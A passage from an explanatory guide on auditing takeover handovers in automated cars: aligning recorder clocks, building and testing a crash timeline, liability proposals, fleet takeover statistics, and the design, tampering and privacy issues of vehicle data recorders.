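An auditor who assumed that the clocks agreed would therefore accept the manufacturer's account. To align the clocks, the auditor looks for an event that both devices recorded. The automation computer recorded the jolt of the impact at 10.5 seconds. The event data recorder measures time from the impact, which happened at 10.0 seconds, so the auditor subtracts 0.5 seconds from every time on the automation computer's clock. The correction also lengthens the driver's takeover time from 6.2 to 6.7 seconds, because the fast clock timed the takeover request but not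 the steering.

The corrected times still have a margin of error. With ten readings a second, a device may record an event up to 0.1 seconds late. The system therefore switched off between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds before the impact, and the driver steered between 2.3 and 2.4 seconds before it. The system switched off at least 0.2 seconds before the driver steered, so the corrected order holds. With only two readings a second, the ranges would overlap and the auditor would have to report the order as unknown.

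Clocks can drift, so a correction based on one shared event may not hold for the whole recording. A second shared event is a useful check, especially on a long recording. A recorder can make this easier by storing the system's own time alongside the recorder's. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for recorders in robots, requires every operational record to include both times in case the two clocks differ.

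### Writing the timeline and testing it

The timeline needs to show control inputs, system mode, requests and alerts, and human attention separately. Here, each has its own column.

| Time | Control inputs | System mode | Requests and alerts | Driver's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | System steers and holds 90 km/h | On | None; system detects the lorry | On the tablet |
| 1.0 s | No change | On | Takeover request: tone and message | On the tablet |
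| 3.4 s | No change | On | Request continues | Looks up |
| 5.8 s | Driver's hand on the wheel, not turning it | On | Request continues | Unknown: her arm blocks the camera |
| 7.3 s | Nobody steers | Off | Request ends without a signal | Unknown |
| 7.7 s | Driver steers left | Off | None | Unknown |
| 8.4 s | Driver brakes hard | Off | None | Unknown |
| 10.0 s | Car hits the lorry at 44 km/h | Off | None | Unknown |

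The auditor should leave the gaps in the last column. Any inference that she was looking at the lorry at 7.7 seconds because she steered away from it belongs in the auditor's reasoning. Even "looks up" means only that the camera detected a change in the direction of her gaze.

The driver's own account may fill part of the gap. In Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, volunteers acted out an accident involving a robotic suit. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the suit's log. An auditor would benefit from interviewing the driver before she sees the log, because seeing it may lead her to remember events that fit it.

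The auditor then tests the timeline against evidence that did not come from the car. On this motorway the lane markings repeat every 18 metres, which a car at 90 km/h covers in 0.72 seconds, or 18 frames of the dashcam video. Miscounting by one frame would change the calculated speed by about 6%, but over five markings the error falls to about 1%, which is precise enough to check the car's own speed figure. Böhm and colleagues also recommend measuring the scene in three dimensions, so that an investigator can correct the car's own video for lens distortion and then use it to check the distances and speeds its system calculated.

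The dashcam also shows the brake lights coming on 40 frames before the impact, which matches the 1.6 seconds in the event data recorder and confirms that the two sources are aligned. The footage can't confirm who acted first, because even on a bend with a radius of a kilometre, a car with nobody steering would drift only about 5 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, too little to see from behind. The auditor should therefore state that the finding on who acted first depends entirely on two logs from the same car.

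### Judging authority, time budget and clarity

A handover can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single overall verdict doesn't show what needs fixing. The distances below assume a steady 90 km/h until the driver braked, then full braking at 8 m/s².

**Authority.** When the system issued its request, the lorry was 215 metres ahead. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped the car in 78 metres. When the system switched off, the lorry was still 57 metres away, and full braking would have stopped the car in 39. Until then, the system had enough authority to prevent the crash but did not use it. An auditor would compare this with what the manufacturer told the approval authority. Chen and Hynd (2025) propose a similar comparison of a system's planned actions, its actual actions and its maker's earlier safety claims in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project for the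 UK's Department for Transport.

**Time budget.** Full braking could have prevented the crash up to the 8.0-second mark, which gave the driver a budget of 7.0 seconds from the request. Her takeover time of 6.7 seconds was within it, but she steered first and braked 0.4 seconds too late. The budget was also two seconds shorter than the average the experiments recommended. The short budget does not clear her completely, since she looked up with 155 metres left and could have prevented the crash by braking at any time in the next 4.6 seconds.

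**Clarity.** She noticed the request within 2.4 seconds. The system then switched off without a signal, and nobody steered for 10 metres. An auditor should also ask whether the message mentioned an obstacle or only told her to take over. In a simulator study of 72 people, the probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one, according to the UC Davis paper *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning, so a clear warning does not guarantee a workable handover.

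At Level 2 there may be no takeover request to judge. For crashes that investigators attribute to inattention, Koopman proposes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* asking whether the monitoring system detected that the driver was not paying enough attention, and whether its alert made the car reduce the risk, for example by slowing down. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise car issued two alerts in the half-minute before the crash and kept going at nearly 75 mph.

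### Who is liable during a handover

The timeline does not settle who should pay or face prosecution. Aviation investigators use what they collect only to improve safety, and Winfield and colleagues explain that keeping this work separate from liability encourages people to speak openly. Most road crashes have no such separation, because police, insurers and engineers all want the same log. An auditor can at least finish the timeline and the three judgements before anyone discusses blame. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that researchers asked almost 5,000 people about crashes in which the driver and the car had both made mistakes. The respondents blamed the driver more, and auditors may well do the same.

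The most detailed proposal on liability comes from William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), they propose that the law recognise a "Computer Driver", which would be negligent if it drove with less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence, according to Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. A victim could then sue because the car ran a red light, without having to prove a defect in its software.

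Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, replace the SAE levels with four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Rules for the transitions determine when responsibility passes from the computer to the human. During part of the takeover period, the human could not legally be at fault. Koopman has suggested ten seconds, in an explanation of the proposal quoted in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*: "there is a 10-second safe harbor for the human to regain control". The ten seconds would start with a takeover request, or when the driver ignored warnings from the monitoring system.

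The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. The safe harbour would stop a manufacturer from shifting liability to the driver with a last-second request. But according to Koopman's summary of the proposal, drivers would still have to intervene when a person could reasonably be expected to know that they should.

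In the invented crash, the impact came 9.0 seconds after the request, one second before the safe harbour ended. The disputed 0.4 seconds could still matter, because Koopman ties the duty of care to whoever is steering. According to the manufacturer, the driver chose to take the wheel early, and a court would have to decide whether that ended her protection. On the corrected timeline, the computer gave up the steering with 3.7 seconds of the safe harbour left.

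The ten-second period comes from UN Regulation 157, which no American state had adopted when Widen and Koopman discussed it in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). They ask whether a car could leave its driver in a position from which no reasonable person could recover, even within the ten seconds. A fixed period gives courts certainty, but it would not protect a driver who crashed after 10.5 seconds, even if the crash was already unavoidable at the start. An auditor should therefore report how much time had passed since the request and whether a crash was still avoidable when the driver took control.

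The same log entry can have different legal consequences in different countries. Chen and Hynd write that in Great Britain, if a record shows that the automated system was in control, the company behind it would be legally liable instead of the person in the driver's seat. Widen and Koopman point out that an American court can hold the driver criminally responsible even while a Level 3 system is engaged, whatever the manufacturer says in its manual.

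### Auditing a fleet before anyone crashes

Nearly all handovers end without a crash, and studying these can reveal a problem before it causes one. Airlines and hospitals each run hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year into minor incidents and near misses, usually within days or weeks, according to Winfield and colleagues. A manufacturer could investigate every missed takeover in the same way. A regulator could start by counting four things.

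| Count | How to express it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover requests | Per 1,000 hours of automated driving, by reason | A system that recognises fewer of its own limits issues fewer requests |
| Missed takeovers | Share of requests without a deliberate response within the time budget | A small sample may contain none of the slowest drivers |
| Overrides | Per 1,000 hours, separately for accelerator, brake and steering | Impatience, a necessary correction and a wrong pedal can look alike |
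| Use outside intended conditions | Share of hours, by type of limit | A car that cannot detect fog records no driving in fog |

These counts mean little without the hours or distance driven. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) asked the US Congress to make manufacturers report both. He also wanted them to report hard braking, analyze whether there was anything to brake for, and proactively collect crash data whenever the automation had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. Requiring proactive collection would close the gap in the American reporting order, which covers only crashes that the manufacturer knows about.

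Even if a manufacturer reports no missed takeovers in 300 requests, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%, because a fleet with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 successes in a row. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 requests without a miss.

The number of takeovers at Level 2 is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 hours, and the drivers in each take over 98 times.

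| | Situations the system mishandled | Share that drivers caught | Takeovers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 100 | 98% | 98 | 2 |
| Fleet B | 140 | 70% | 98 | 42 |

The takeover counts are identical, but Fleet B's drivers missed 21 times as many problems. A manufacturer could present either count as proof of good automation. Better automation can cause the inattention. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake if it fails at the thousandth. A car that stopped at only half of the signs would keep its driver alert or lead them to switch the feature off.

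To tell the fleets apart, an auditor has to find the situations in which nobody acted. The auditor can search for late emergency braking, drifting out of the lane and very close passes, and check records of where the drivers were looking at the time. Most missed problems do no harm, so a search limited to crashes would find few of Fleet B's 42.

A car's design partly determines how often drivers use its automation outside the intended conditions. Koopman argues that the car should enforce its own limits, because a driver can't judge exactly when lane paint has become too faded for a camera or when haze has become fog. On that view, a high count of such use is evidence against the manufacturer as much as against its customers.

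### Better recorders and the objections to them

Even a perfectly aligned timeline of the invented crash would not explain why the system held its speed for more than six seconds and then switched off. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a recorder that might explain this. Like a flight data recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the internal state of the robot or autonomous system carrying it. In the 2022 draft standard, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft includes a field for each decision and the reason for it.

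That field is optional, however, as are all the fields for sensors and motors, so a recorder could follow the draft and still leave out what makes an ethical black box different. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed the questions that needed research: what to record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection.

For road vehicles, standard 1616.1 from the engineering association IEEE (2023) defines data elements for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5 and sets common technical requirements for storing them. It also specifies a lock for the diagnostic port, the socket garages use to read a car's computers, to prevent people from manipulating data through it.

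#### Accuracy and tampering

A port lock protects against an owner or a garage with a plug-in tool, but not against a manufacturer that can reach the car over the mobile network. The black box draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which is a number calculated from the record's contents. This will detect accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

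Researchers at the insurer Allianz favour sending the data automatically to a neutral trustee, as do Böhm and colleagues. A copy sent straight after a crash would survive a fire, and nobody could secretly edit it later. Böhm and colleagues add that the car could then delete its own copy, so that a later buyer could not read the seller's data. Deleting it would be a mistake in any disputed case, because comparing two copies is one of the few ways an auditor can discover that one has changed. In the Key Largo case, data recovered from the car revealed what Tesla had on its servers.

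A trustee cannot supply data that the car never recorded or correct an inaccurate sensor, and a manufacturer's own data may contradict the event data recorder. An auditor can test for missing and inaccurate data by driving the same model with the same software on a track and comparing the car's log with readings from independent instruments on board. American investigators did something similar when they photographed a man holding a phone in a Ford and found that the car classified his gaze as on the road.

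#### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

*Needs and Requirements of EDR for Automated Vehicles* presents both the case for recording more data and the privacy problem this creates. In it, Gwehenberger, Braxmeier and colleagues studied 297 German motorway claims. Without vehicle data, they could not establish the cause of 51% of the injury claims, or of 62% of policyholders' collision claims for damage to their own cars. They then judged which recorder would have resolved each unexplained case.

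| What the recorder stores | Injury claims resolved | Own-damage claims resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and crash data | 42% | 11% |
| Plus the driver's use of the controls | 52% | 18% |
| Plus objects detected all round the car | 84% | 51% |
| Plus video of the driver | 97% | 90% |
| Plus video ahead and behind | 100% | 100% |

For own-damage claims, the largest gain comes from filming the driver, which is also the most intrusive kind of recording. Many of those cars had left the road for no obvious reason, and a cabin camera might show whether the driver was asleep, using a phone or having a medical emergency. The percentages are probably too high, because Gwehenberger and colleagues worked from claim files and assumed that each device would capture what an investigator needed. The cars were also driven manually, so the results apply to automated driving only by analogy.

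They recommend recording from 30 seconds before a collision to 10 seconds after it, to include the whole takeover. In the hypothetical crash, the images that the new UN rules require would begin two seconds after the takeover request.

Böhm and colleagues answer the privacy objection by saving video only after an event such as an accident, so the people in it would be witnesses rather than uninvolved passers-by. This answer is good for outside cameras but weaker for the cabin, where a passenger may have had nothing to do with the crash, and for fleet audits, which look at drives where nothing went wrong. Fleet audits can mostly use counts, without names or images.

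Cost is a smaller obstacle. Chen and Hynd separated the data investigators must have from the data that would be nice to have, and wrote their specification to limit the recording burden on manufacturers. Recording the steering angle ten times a second takes very little space compared with video, so there is little reason to save money on the data that establish who acted first.

Genuine trade secrets deserve protection. An auditor could examine a system's source code or its detailed list of detected objects under a confidentiality agreement. The time of a takeover request or the position of a pedal needs no such protection. Koopman asked Congress for much stricter limits on what companies can black out of crash narratives, with a presumption in favour of publication. The manufacturer should have to justify each omission, since it writes the log, chooses what goes in it and may be liable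 for what it shows.
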